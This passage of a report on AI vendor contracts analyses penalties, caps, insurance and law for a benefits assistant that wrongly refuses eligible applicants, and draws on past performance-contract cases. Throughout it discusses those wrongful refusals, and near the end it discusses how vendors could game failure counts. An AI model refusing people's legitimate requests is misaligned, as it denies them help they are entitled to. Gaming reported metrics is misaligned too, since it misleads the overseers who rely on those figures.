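In the benefits example, random checks of 1,000 answers a month detect 1% of wrongful refusals. A refusal that does $1,000 of harm therefore needs a penalty of $100,000, which is twice the vendor's monthly fee.

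Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this the "multiplier principle" because the penalty is the harm multiplied by one over the probability of punishment. Lawyers and economists also use the idea to explain why courts sometimes award more than a victim has lost. For example, Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that the extra money is justified when whoever caused the harm might have escaped liability.

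The table applies the rule to the three ways of finding wrongful refusals described earlier, assuming that the assistant makes ten a month.

| Method | Detection probability | Penalty needed | Months in which the vendor pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1,000 random answers | 1% | $100,000 | 90% |
| Check 1,000 random refusals | 20% | $5,000 | 11% |
| Check every refusal that an AI grader flags | 97% | $1,031 | Almost none |

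The vendor pays an average of $10,000 a month in every row, but in the first row the amount depends largely on luck. A vendor with ten wrongful refusals every month would have a 30% chance of paying nothing for a whole year. The first two methods also take the same number of checks, so the agency should improve detection before it considers a very large penalty.

Any penalty large enough to deter failures also makes it worthwhile to hide them. Under each of these schemes, a vendor that halved the probability of detection by making refusals vaguer would save $5,000 a month, the same amount it would save by preventing five failures.

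### When a smaller penalty is enough

The h/d rule assumes that the vendor's behavior doesn't affect the probability of detection. Craswell points out that this probability often falls when behavior improves, which itself rewards the vendor for improving.

In Craswell's example, a firm has a 1% chance of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. By changing its operations, it could limit the damage to $5 million, which would reduce the expected harm by $10,000. If the firm has a 25% chance of being held liable either way, the change saves it only $2,500, so damages have to be four times the harm. But if the chance of liability also falls, from 25% to 10%, the change saves the firm $10,000 without a multiplier.

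A fixed random sample doesn't have this effect, because each wrongful refusal is equally likely to be found. The agency could create it by checking a good vendor less often. Suppose it checks 20% of refusals while the assistant makes ten wrongful ones a month, and 10% once the number falls to five. The vendor would expect two penalties a month at first and one every two months after the improvement. A penalty of about $3,300 would then match the $5,000 reduction in harm, while the h/d rule would give $5,000 to $10,000. But the vendor would have little reason to go below five, since preventing another wrongful refusal would save it only about $330.

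### How a cap affects grave failures

The example contract caps total penalties at $7,500 a month, so the agency could never collect a $100,000 penalty. If each wrongful refusal has a 1% chance of being detected and ten occur in a month, the vendor would expect to pay at most about $720 for the $10,000 of harm that month.

Even when the agency detects every failure, the cap can remove the vendor's financial reason to prevent wrongful refusals. Once 375 minor errors, such as wrong opening hours, have used up the cap, a wrongful refusal adds nothing to what the vendor owes.

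The human review described earlier, in which caseworkers check the 760 refusals that an AI grader has flagged, costs the vendor $3,800 a month and prevents about 9.7 of the ten wrongful refusals.

| Minor errors in the month | Penalties without review | Penalties with review | Vendor's gain or loss from the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7,500 | $300 | $3,400 gain |
| 100 | $7,500 | $2,300 | $1,400 gain |
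| 170 | $7,500 | $3,700 | None |
| 300 | $7,500 | $6,300 | $2,600 loss |
| 375 or more | $7,500 | $7,500 | $3,800 loss |

The review prevents about $9,700 of harm in every row, but the vendor has a financial reason to pay for it only if the assistant makes fewer than 170 minor errors. Vendors whose assistants make the most minor errors therefore have the least financial reason to prevent grave failures.

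### Limited assets and higher prices

Even if the agency removed the cap, a vendor couldn't pay more than it has. In Craswell's example, a thinly capitalized firm can pay $10 million at most. Threatening it with a $20 million penalty may have no more effect than a $10 million one, and could have less if the firm's owners respond by keeping less money in the firm. A small AI vendor could likewise set up a separate company to sign the benefits contract. Craswell says a common answer is to make the penalty as large as the firm can pay and then improve detection, although better detection has its own costs.

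Large penalties also make disputes more expensive. If one wrongful refusal costs $100,000, the vendor will spend a lot on contesting borderline cases.

A vendor that can pay the penalties will raise its price to cover them. If it expects ten wrongful refusals a month and the penalties equal the harm, it will want about $10,000 on top of its $50,000 fee. The agency gets that $10,000 back on average, so the higher price isn't really a loss. The penalties may also help the agency choose a vendor, because one that expects only two wrongful refusals a month can charge $8,000 less.

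The vendor may also charge more because its penalties are uncertain. Craswell thinks that courts can usually treat large public companies as indifferent to risk, since their shareholders hold many other investments. A startup with one large contract is more exposed, and would probably want much more than $10,000 a month to accept an occasional $100,000 bill. A damage multiplier also exposes the customer to risk, which few software buyers want. Craswell compares it to a lottery ticket, because the buyer pays more up front for a chance of a larger payout later.

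### Separate caps, termination and bonds

Giving the most serious class of failures its own cap is usually a better solution. The agency could keep the $7,500 cap for minor errors and needless handoffs and add a $25,000 cap for wrongful refusals. If the agency detected 20% of wrongful refusals and charged $5,000 for each one detected, the new cap would cover five detected refusals. A vendor with ten wrongful refusals a month would exceed that cap in fewer than 1% of months, so preventing one more refusal would nearly always save the vendor money.

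A supercap is a liability limit for a particular kind of harm that is higher than the contract's general cap. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) describes it as the general cap multiplied by some factor, and as a middle ground between unlimited liability and a cap that is too low. It lists data breaches, intellectual property infringement and harm to third parties as possible uses. According to EPIC's *Beyond the Sandbox* (2026), a guide from an American insurance broker, separate higher limits for data privacy and regulatory fines are becoming the norm in large companies' AI contracts.

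The right to end the contract can be a stronger threat than any of these sums. If the vendor earns $10,000 a month in profit and the contract has two years left, termination would cost it $240,000, and the agency wouldn't have to collect anything. National Law Review suggests allowing termination when a system's outputs are consistently biased or inaccurate. But the threat is weak if the agency has no replacement ready, and it weakens as the contract nears its end.

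A performance bond is a promise by a bank or a specialized company, called a surety, to pay the purchaser up to a fixed amount if the vendor fails to perform. Bonds are common in construction. They protect the purchaser if the vendor runs out of money. The surety normally recovers what it pays from the vendor, so the vendor still has a reason to avoid failures. Bonds seem better suited to a single large event, such as the vendor walking away or not paying the penalties it owes, than to dozens of small charges. The National Law Review and EPIC guides both recommend insurance but don't mention bonds.

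### What insurance covers

Insurance also helps a vendor pay penalties, but it can weaken the incentive to prevent failures. If an insurer pays the penalties, preventing a failure saves the vendor nothing until the policy comes up for renewal. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, restores some of the incentive. Some insurers also inspect a system before covering it.

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI model performance since 2018. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps 26 insurance products and exclusions that bear on AI, and describes Munich Re's product as backing for a performance guarantee that a vendor gives its customers. Such coverage could suit a severity-weighted contract, because ordinary liability policies often exclude penalties that a company has agreed to pay.

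In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began selling a version for AI vendors with up to 15 million euros or dollars of cover, as Mixides (2026) reported in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. It pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. If that target were overall accuracy, the policy would not account for rare, severe failures, the same problem as in a contract with an accuracy target.

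Other policies cover claims by the people harmed. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* covers third parties' financial losses from AI errors and hallucinations, and Leung and colleagues report a limit of $25 million. They also list a $50 million product from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which ties its cover to an audit of the AI system.

In all, they found eight products whose sellers publicly claim to cover hallucinations. They relied on public statements, so their study doesn't establish what any insurer would pay on a particular claim. The market is still small. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says one can name every company in the first group of sellers.

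Insurance doesn't eliminate the cost of expected errors. One policy, described in Insurance Business' *AI makes mistakes?*, covers a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans. It pays only if the model's "excess errors" cause defaults to exceed its predictions. In the benefits example, ten wrongful refusals a month would be an ordinary cost of business, which an insurer would add to the premium. Insurance is meant for events like a jump to 1,000 after a bad update, which would do $1 million of harm, more than the vendor earns in a year. EPIC therefore advises purchasers to base the insurance they require on the worst plausible loss rather than the value of the contract.

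Insurers also worry most about bad updates, because many companies depend on the same few models. Insurance works best when losses are independent, but one developer's mistake could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers these combined losses. A vendor's policy might still pay for that vendor's share, but this is unclear from the policies they studied.

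### Which insurers exclude AI losses

Many companies have relied on insurance policies that don't mention AI. For instance, a vendor's errors-and-omissions policy, which pays for financial losses from faulty work, could cover mistakes made by its software. Insurers are now removing some of this coverage.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the US, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance and remove cover for harms such as bodily injury and property damage (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The exclusions define generative AI broadly, to include any trained model that can create content or responses (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026).

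These exclusions would matter a lot to a hospital's vendor, since a wrong drug dose can injure someone. They matter less to the benefits vendor, because a wrongful refusal causes only financial loss. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion is a bigger problem for the benefits vendor, because the insurer wrote it for errors-and-omissions policies, among others.

Leung and colleagues also list AI exclusion filings by AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia. A filing with state regulators allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show that the insurer has added it to many policies. In July 2026 a Verisk executive who helped write the three standard exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

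Some companies may not realize that they have lost insurance cover for AI. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it, and that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so it has an interest in the subject. Still, an agency that requires its vendor to have errors-and-omissions insurance should read the policy, because the certificate may not show an AI exclusion.

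### American law on agreed damages

A vendor that can pay a large penalty may still not have to, because American courts enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss.

For sales of goods, the rule is § 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that nearly every state has adopted. New York State Senate's *Liquidation or Limitation of Damages; Deposits* (2014) gives New York's version. The sum a contract sets as damages must be reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual harm, the difficulty of proving the loss, and the inconvenience of getting an adequate remedy some other way. An unreasonably large sum is "void as a penalty".

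An AI service will often fall under general contract law instead. The usual guide there is § 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary that courts often follow. LegalSifter, a contract-review company, says that the rules in the two texts are basically the same, and that writing "this is not a penalty" in the contract makes little or no difference.

A penalty set at h/d would probably fail this test. Edlin and Schwartz, in *Optimal Penalties in Contracts*, describe the rule using a multiplier, which is the agreed sum divided by what the other party expected to gain from performance. Courts enforce the sum if the multiplier is one or less and refuse if it is higher. A $100,000 penalty for a $1,000 harm has a multiplier of 100.

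Edlin and Schwartz think the rule is a mistake. Parties sometimes choose a high multiplier for a bad reason, such as keeping a competitor out of the market, but they may also need one to encourage worthwhile investment. Edlin and Schwartz would have courts ask what the multiplier is for and ignore its size. That argument would help a purchaser that wanted its vendor to invest in safety, but it isn't the law.

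The agency might do better with a contract that defines the breach as the estimated number of wrongful refusals in the month and sets damages at $1,000 for each. If the agency finds one wrongful refusal in a random 1% of answers, the best estimate for the month is 100 refusals and $100,000 of harm. The vendor would pay the same as under h/d, but the sum would be an estimate of total loss rather than a hundredfold charge for one mistake.

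It's uncertain whether a court would accept this, and the vendor could fairly object that one refusal in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with anything from about three to more than 500 in the whole month. The estimate would be much better if the agency sampled only refusals and added up the results over a year.

If a court strikes out the agreed sum as too large, the agency can still claim damages, but it has to prove its loss and could end up with very little. The official comment on § 2-718, reproduced in Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, says that courts might also strike out an unreasonably small sum as unconscionable. A public agency that negotiated its own contract would probably find it hard to argue that the sum was unconscionable.

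### British and French law

British courts give purchasers more room. In the leading decision, *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi; ParkingEye Limited v Beavis*, the UK Supreme Court held that a sum is a penalty if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interests" that the innocent party has in seeing the contract performed (Davies and Curtain, 2015). Those interests may go beyond compensation, and the court said that a clause isn't unlawful just because it is meant to deter.

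In the parking case, Barry Beavis challenged an £85 charge for overstaying in a free two-hour car park. New Law Journal's *Bad news on parking from Supreme Court* (2015) reports that he lost. The court held that the parking company had a legitimate interest in charging drivers who overstayed, beyond recovering any loss.

A benefits agency has a legitimate interest in deterring wrongful refusals, including those it never finds. It could argue that a $5,000 penalty is proportionate when it detects only one wrongful refusal in five. A $100,000 penalty would be much harder to defend, partly because the agency could have detected far more wrongful refusals with the same number of checks.

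An older British case, *Dunlop* (1915), gives some support for severity classes. One of the judges, Lord Dunedin, wrote that a sum is presumed to be a penalty if it is the same for breaches of very different gravity. A contract that charges $20 for wrong opening hours and $1,000 for a wrongful refusal should be less likely to raise that presumption than one that charges $1,000 for both. The presumption can be overcome, though, and the court upheld the sum in *Dunlop*.

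Edlin and Schwartz note that civil-law countries generally enforce penalties unless they are extravagant. In France, article 1231-5 of the Civil Code lets a judge reduce an agreed sum that is manifestly excessive or increase one that is derisory. The parties can't contract out of this power.

The table gives a rough prediction for two penalties set at h/d.

| Legal system | $100,000 at 1% detection | $5,000 at 20% detection | If the sum is too high |
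|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost certainly unenforceable | Probably unenforceable | The purchaser has to prove its loss |
| United Kingdom | Probably unenforceable | Has a reasonable chance | The purchaser has to prove its loss |
| France | A judge would probably reduce it | A judge might reduce it | The judge substitutes a lower sum |

A French purchaser therefore risks less by setting a high penalty, since it would still collect something. But neither side can be sure how much the vendor will end up owing, and the vendor may charge more because of that uncertainty.

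### A dispute over late software

Courts decide more than whether an agreed sum is too large. In *Triple Point v PTT*, which reached the UK Supreme Court in 2021, PTT, a Thai energy company, had ordered trading software from Triple Point. Under the contract, Triple Point owed 0.1% of the price of undelivered work for each day of delay. It finished some stages late and never finished the rest, and PTT ended the contract.

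The trial judge awarded PTT about $3.5 million in agreed damages. The Court of Appeal reduced this to about $155,000 because it thought the clause applied only to work the supplier had eventually completed. The Supreme Court restored the full sum. A majority also held that the negligence exception to the contract's liability cap covered careless work under the contract itself.

Similar questions could easily arise under an AI contract. The parties should specify whether penalties keep accruing after the vendor switches the assistant off or the agency gives notice. They should also decide whether careless testing of a model update lifts the cap, because an exception for negligence might make the vendor liable for far more than the severity-weighted penalties.

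### When the harm falls on someone else

Penalties in the benefits contract are also legally weak because most of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant. American courts usually compare an agreed sum with the loss to the party owed performance, here the agency. The agency's loss is far smaller than the applicant's and, as noted earlier, may even be negative. A vendor could therefore challenge the $1,000 penalty as excessive even if the agency detected every refusal.

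A hospital is in a stronger position because a patient who receives the wrong dose can often sue it, so the patient's harm becomes partly the hospital's own loss. The benefits agency could put itself in a similar position by promising to compensate people whom the assistant wrongly turns away. It would then have a loss of its own to recover, and the money would reach the people harmed. The size of the penalty would also be easier to justify, because it could match the compensation.

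An indemnity, a promise to cover claims that other people bring against the purchaser, helps only when someone makes a claim. National Law Review recommends that indemnities sit outside the liability cap, so that the purchaser doesn't have to pay any third-party damages above the cap. That works well if injured patients sue, but someone who believes a wrongful refusal won't make a claim.

British law is more favorable here. In *Dunlop*, a tire manufacturer charged a garage £5 for each item sold below the list price, and the court upheld the charge. One of the judges, Lord Atkinson, accepted that the manufacturer lost nothing directly from such a sale, but reasoned that widespread undercutting would damage its whole distribution system. A benefits agency could similarly argue that wrongful refusals defeat its purpose of paying eligible people, even when they don't cost it money.

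Who receives the payment matters a great deal to a victim, such as the person who couldn't pay the rent, but it matters little for deterrence. Craswell therefore treats fines paid to the state and damages paid to victims as largely interchangeable.

### Service credits as price adjustments

A purchaser can avoid some of these problems by making quality part of the price. The British penalty rule applies only to what a party owes for breaking a contract. In *Cavendish*, the seller of a business competed with it and, under a clause in the contract, lost the right to later payments. Blackstone Chambers explains that the court treated the clause as a price adjustment and therefore not as a penalty.

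The benefits contract could set the monthly fee at $50,000 minus $1,000 for each wrongful refusal the agency finds. The British service-credit schedule described earlier takes this approach. The agency wouldn't need to show that $1,000 was an estimate of its loss, which would help when most of the harm falls on applicants.

A fee reduction can't sensibly exceed the fee, so the agency could never take back more than $50,000 in a month. At 1% detection, the penalty needed is $100,000, so a single detected refusal would use up the whole fee and cover only half the penalty. At 20% detection and $5,000 each, the tenth detected refusal would use up the fee. Courts, especially in the US, may also disregard what the contract calls the reduction. A vendor could reasonably ask why one bad reply among 100,000, each sold for 50 cents, makes the month's service worth $5,000 less.

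A bonus may be legally safer than a penalty, because failing to earn a bonus isn't normally a breach, so the rules on agreed damages are less likely to apply. Suppose the agency pays $40,000 plus a bonus of $20,000, which shrinks by $1,000 for each wrongful refusal it finds. A vendor with ten detected refusals would receive $50,000, and preventing one of them would have earned it another $1,000, just as under a penalty. The bonus would run out after 20 detected refusals, so the agency would have to make it large enough to cover a month with unusually many.

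## What older performance contracts show

Even a lawful penalty of the right size might improve the vendor's score without improving its actual performance. Severity-weighted AI contracts are too new to show how often that happens, so the best evidence comes from older arrangements for aircraft engines, highways and health care. Paying for reliable engines and fast roadwork seems to have produced large, real improvements. The evidence on penalties for grave medical failures is much weaker, and in two English health services, staff altered the records.

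### Aircraft engines

Under a traditional engine maintenance contract, an airline pays for parts and labor each time an engine needs work, so the manufacturer earns more when engines break down. Under a performance-based contract, which Rolls-Royce pioneered, the airline pays a fee for each hour its aircraft fly, and the manufacturer pays for repairs. An unplanned repair takes several weeks on average, so a breakdown costs the manufacturer both the repair and the lost fees. Longer breakdowns cost it more, so the contract doesn't need to sort them into severity classes.

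Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, used Rolls-Royce records from July 2002 to July 2007 to compare engines on performance contracts with other engines. Their main sample was 305 engines belonging to 48 customers, and they measured how long each engine flew between unplanned removals from an aircraft. Engines on performance contracts averaged 6,575 hours, 9% more than the 6,016 hours for the others. After a simple adjustment for things like the engine's age and the size of the customer's fleet, the difference fell to 30 hours.

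But customers chose their own contracts. A performance contract works like insurance against breakdowns, so it appeals most to customers who expect to use their engines hard. To correct for this, Guajardo and colleagues estimated how likely each engine was to have a performance contract, based on the customer's fleet and location and the engine model's age. They then used that estimate when comparing reliability. With the correction, a performance contract added about 2,500 hours between unplanned removals, and they estimated the improvement at 25–40%.

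This result deserves some caution because it depends heavily on a statistical correction. The same customer characteristics predict both which contract a customer has and how reliable its engines are, so the correction relies on an assumption about how the unobserved differences between customers are distributed. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 882 to 4,168 hours. Still, the result held up in many alternative versions of the model, and differences in maintenance could plausibly explain it. Engines on performance contracts averaged 0.56 scheduled removals each, compared with 0.35 for the others. More frequent scheduled maintenance seems to account for roughly 15% of the gain. The rest may come from better work at each visit, such as replacing parts before they fail.

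### Highway construction

Highway departments have a problem much like the benefits agency's, because most of the harm from slow roadwork falls on commuters, who aren't parties to the contract. Some departments respond by choosing contractors on promised speed as well as price, and charging them for each day they finish late.

Lewis and Bajari (2011) studied this approach in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, using projects that the California Department of Transportation awarded between 2003 and 2008. Projects with time incentives finished 30–40% faster than otherwise similar projects. The state paid more for them, but the gain to commuters exceeded the extra cost.

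*Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, a separate study of Minnesota highway contracts by Lewis and Bajari, uses daily records of planned work, hours worked and delays. It found evidence of moral hazard, here meaning that contractors work less hard when other people bear the harm from delays. Its simulations suggest that better-designed incentives would benefit the public substantially without making contractors' income much riskier.

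A completion date is hard to fake because the department can see whether the road is open. A contractor could still finish early by doing poor work, so the department has to inspect the road too.

### Medicare's refusal to pay for complications

In October 2008 Medicare, the US government's health insurance program mainly for older people, ended the extra payments that hospitals could often claim when patients developed any of eight complications it considered reasonably preventable. These included injuries from falls, severe pressure ulcers (bedsores), and infections from urinary catheters and central lines (tubes placed in large veins). Of the older cases, this rule is the closest to a severity-weighted term because it withheld money for a short list of grave failures.

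*Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters, Daniels and colleagues, 2015) examined those four complications in up to 1,381 hospitals. After the nonpayment rule took effect, the trend improved by 11% for central-line infections and 10% for catheter infections. These percentages measure changes in the trend, not how many infections hospitals prevented. Falls and pressure ulcers kept declining at about the same pace as before the rule.

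Waters and colleagues think the difference arose because hospitals knew how to prevent infections. In 2006, a project in more than 100 Michigan intensive care units reported cutting central-line infections by up to 66%. Other hospitals could copy its short list of steps, such as sterile insertion. Preventing falls and pressure ulcers takes constant attention across many wards, and there was less evidence about what worked. One review found that even programs combining several methods might reduce falls by 20% at best, and clinicians doubted that every pressure ulcer was preventable. Where nobody knows how to prevent a failure, Waters and colleagues suggest paying for research instead of relying on penalties to prompt it.

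The Michigan project could also explain the improvement, since it had changed how doctors thought about infections before Medicare changed its payments. The rule applied nationwide, so there was no comparison group. Waters and colleagues had only nine months of infection data from before the rule, and the slight rise in infections during those months was not statistically significant.

An earlier study by Lee and colleagues had 33 months of data from before the rule and found no significant effect on either infection. It covered fewer hospitals, and more of them were teaching hospitals, but its longer baseline makes it easier to separate the rule's effect from a change already under way. The evidence that nonpayment itself reduced infections is therefore fairly weak.

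*Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* describes a broader penalty that Medicare added later. The program began comparing hospitals' infection rates in October 2014 and cuts payments to the worst performers by up to 1%. Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, compared infections after two targeted operations, colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy, with infections after operations that the program didn't target. Gai found that the penalty had no significant effect but urges caution about this result. The data end in September 2015, only about a year after the program began. The incentive may also have been weakened by the program's design, which penalizes the worst quarter of hospitals, so a hospital safely outside that group saves nothing by improving.

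| Study | Failures | Hospitals and period | Source of data | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Central-line and catheter infections | 398 hospitals or health systems, 2006–2011 | Infection surveillance reports | None found |
| Waters and colleagues | The same infections, falls with injury, severe pressure ulcers | Up to 1,381 hospitals, 2006–2010 (infections from 2008) | Nursing-quality database | Better trends for infections only |
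| Gai | Infections after two operations | National sample, 2012–2015 | Hospital discharge records | None found |

Hospitals' bills determine what Medicare pays, so a study based on bills could mistake a change in paperwork for a change in care. *Quality Improvement Initiatives Need Rigorous Evaluation* explains that since January 2008 hospitals have had to state whether each diagnosis was present when the patient arrived. A hospital that marks a severe pressure ulcer as already present can still receive the higher payment. Bills also usually omit the ulcer's stage, which makes it hard to tell severe ulcers from mild ones.

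Waters and colleagues avoided this problem by using a database that hospitals joined to compare their nursing quality and that didn't determine their Medicare payments. The database still had gaps, because hospitals took part voluntarily and staff don't report every fall. The infection scores behind the penalty came from a surveillance system separate from the records Gai used, so hospitals had less reason to change those records.

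### English ambulance targets

English ambulance services had a government target rather than a contract, but the incentives were similar. From 1996 they were supposed to reach 75% of calls about immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. The target then became a key part of the government's published star ratings for health services, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. By the end of 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

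Some of that improvement existed only in the records. The Commission for Health Improvement, a government inspectorate, looked at how many calls had each response time. The number should decline gradually as times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. The commission found evidence of "corrected" times in a third of ambulance services.

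Services could also improve their scores without changing any times. The share of emergency calls that they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and it was unclear when the eight minutes began. Some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that met the definition of life-threatening. There were strong allegations that some services had moved depots from rural areas to towns, where they could reach more people in time.

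Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Hospital waiting times suggest that the targets had some effect. In March 2003 almost no patients in England had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. But hospitals reported these figures themselves, and some had manipulated their waiting lists. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

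The government eventually replaced the ambulance target. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, a review team considered raising scores on the existing targets but decided to design new ones around patients' needs. The new target for the most serious calls was seven minutes and counted the arrival of the right vehicle, so there was less reason to send whatever was nearest just to stop the clock. The old system had also set no target for less urgent patients, who sometimes waited several hours.

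### Altered records in Cornwall

Cornwall's primary care trust, the local public health body, gave the outsourcing company Serco a five-year contract worth about £32 million to provide urgent care when doctors' offices were closed. Each month Serco reported how often it met national standards, such as seeing emergency patients within an hour. A score of 95% or more was rated green, 90–94.9% amber, and anything lower red.

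According to the National Audit Office's *Memorandum on the provision of the out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall* (2013), two employees made 252 unjustified changes to data on 107,000 patient interactions between January and June 2012. In 52 cases they altered the times in the original records. In the other 200 they changed the spreadsheets used for reporting, most often by blaming a delay on the patient. They altered only 0.2% of the data, but this inflated seven of the 152 ratings for those months.

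| Standard | Month in 2012 | Reported | Actual | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients seen within 1 hour | January | 100% | 90% | Amber to green |
| Emergency patients seen within 1 hour | February | 100% | 75% | Red to green |
| Emergency patients seen within 1 hour | March | 100% | 93.75% | Amber to green |
| Urgent patients seen within 2 hours | January | 95.06% | 94.58% | Amber to green |
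| Urgent patients seen within 2 hours | April | 95.01% | 93.71% | Amber to green |
| Urgent patients seen within 2 hours | June | 90.85% | 89.99% | Red to amber |
| Urgent calls assessed within 20 minutes | January | 95.10% | 94.90% | Amber to green |

The largest overstatement was for the most serious cases. Serco saw only about a dozen emergency patients in February, so altering a few records could turn a 75% score into a perfect one. Severity-weighted AI contracts have the same weakness, because the most expensive failures are also the rarest. In the benefits example, a vendor that hid five wrongful refusals would halve the month's count.

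In March 2012, after whistleblowers raised the alarm, the trust asked its auditors to investigate. They checked 80 cases and concluded that Serco's reports were accurate. A random sample of 80 from the 107,000 interactions would have had only about a 17% chance of including an altered one. The auditors also compared the reports with data in Serco's own system, so they could not have noticed changes to that data. The health regulator found that Serco rechecked only the calls it had recorded as failures, so its corrections could only raise the score.

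Serco then ran a full forensic audit, in which two specialists spent about six weeks comparing the system's change logs with recorded calls and drivers' notes. Serco told the National Audit Office that there were probably similar changes before 2012, but didn't check for them.

None of these changes affected what the trust paid Serco. Serco could earn bonuses on five indicators, only one of which involved the national standards, and it received no bonus for that one. Neither employee gained financially or explained the changes. People may therefore misreport a measure even when no money depends on it.

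Serco also regularly had too few clinical staff to fill its shifts, and often moved doctors from home-visit cars to clinics. One of the bonus indicators counted open clinics. Multitask theory predicts this kind of change in effort, although the National Audit Office doesn't say that the bonus caused it.

The two employees left the company. Serco began giving the trust unamended data, and a joint group started meeting every two weeks to review it. The National Audit Office recommended linking payment more clearly to essential quality standards. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall* (2013), the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, called it "disgraceful" that the public had to rely on whistleblowers to learn of the problems. Serco offered to repay £85,000 in bonuses, according to BBC News' *Serco out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall had 'bullying culture'*.

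### How the cases compare

| Case | Who recorded the failure | Contractor's control over the cause | What was at stake | Oversight of harms without a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engines | Manufacturer, but the airline also knew of each breakdown | High, though the airline's use of the engine mattered too | The hourly fee and the cost of repairs | Regulators required scheduled maintenance |
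| Highways | Purchaser could see when the road opened | High, apart from events such as bad weather | A charge for each late day | Purchaser could inspect the road |
| Medicare nonpayment | Hospital | Higher for infections than for falls and pressure ulcers | The extra payment for a complication | Partial, through other quality reporting |
| Ambulances | Ambulance service | Partial, since distance and traffic mattered | Public ratings and managers' jobs | Little, with no target for less urgent patients |
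| Cornwall | Serco | Partial, since the trust had required a new call-assessment system that slowed the service | No payment for the altered measures, but repeated failures could end the contract | Regulator inspected staffing from 2012 |

The engine and highway cases look better than the others on most of these points, so five cases can't show which point matters most. Who recorded the failures probably matters, though, because the proven manipulation occurred where organizations recorded their own performance.

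That lesson applies to AI. A benefits agency can easily overlook a wrongful refusal, as the police could overlook a shooting that ShotSpotter missed, whereas an airline can't overlook a broken engine. The vendor also usually holds the logs, so an agency should receive its own copy of every conversation as it happens. It could also look for the equivalent of the eight-minute spike, such as monthly counts that repeatedly stop just short of a penalty threshold.

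The vendor's control over the cause of a failure matters for AI too. A vendor can reduce wrongful refusals with a known method, such as having caseworkers check doubtful cases, much as hospitals could prevent infections by following a checklist. If nobody knows how to prevent a type of error, a penalty may achieve as little as Medicare's did for falls. The purchaser's behavior can also cause failures. Guajardo and colleagues note that an airline might take less care of its engines when the manufacturer pays for repairs. An agency that expects the vendor to pay for errors might likewise neglect to update its eligibility rules.

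The amounts at stake are harder to compare. The benefits contract puts up to 15% of the fee at risk, a far larger share than Medicare's 1% cut but much less than an engine manufacturer can lose. Harms that carry no penalty are a danger in the benefits contract too. The vendor can let wrongful approvals increase without paying anything, as with the delayed eye appointments.

AI differs most from the older cases in how quickly a contractor can change its product. Rolls-Royce could improve its engines only as they came in for maintenance, and hospitals had to change how staff worked on each ward. An AI vendor can add a filter and change the answers for every user the same day. Both real improvements and harmful changes could therefore spread much faster than they did in these studies.

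An AI vendor can also game its failure count more easily than Serco could. Serco's employees had to change records one at a time, and they left traces that auditors could find. The benefits vendor could tell the assistant never to say that someone doesn't qualify. The count would fall without anyone falsifying a record, and an audit like the one at Serco would find nothing wrong with the data. Fewer employees would need to know about the change, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers. The contract should give the agency a dated history of every change to the prompt, the filters and the model, so that it can compare answers from before and after each one.

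Software makes honest evaluation easier in one respect, because changes can be randomized across users. Researchers have had trouble isolating the effects of older performance terms because engine customers chose their own contracts and Medicare changed its payments for the whole country at once. The benefits agency could have the vendor apply a change to a randomly chosen half of users, then compare how many eligible people in each half later received benefits.

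## Paying AI vendors for each result

Many companies that sell AI customer-service agents now charge for each query the agent resolves and nothing when it fails. These deals resemble the engine contracts, under which Rolls-Royce earned nothing from an engine that wasn't flying. Airlines always know when an engine has stopped, but AI vendors often have to guess whether a customer got the help they needed, and several count it as a success when the customer stops replying.

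### Who charges by the result

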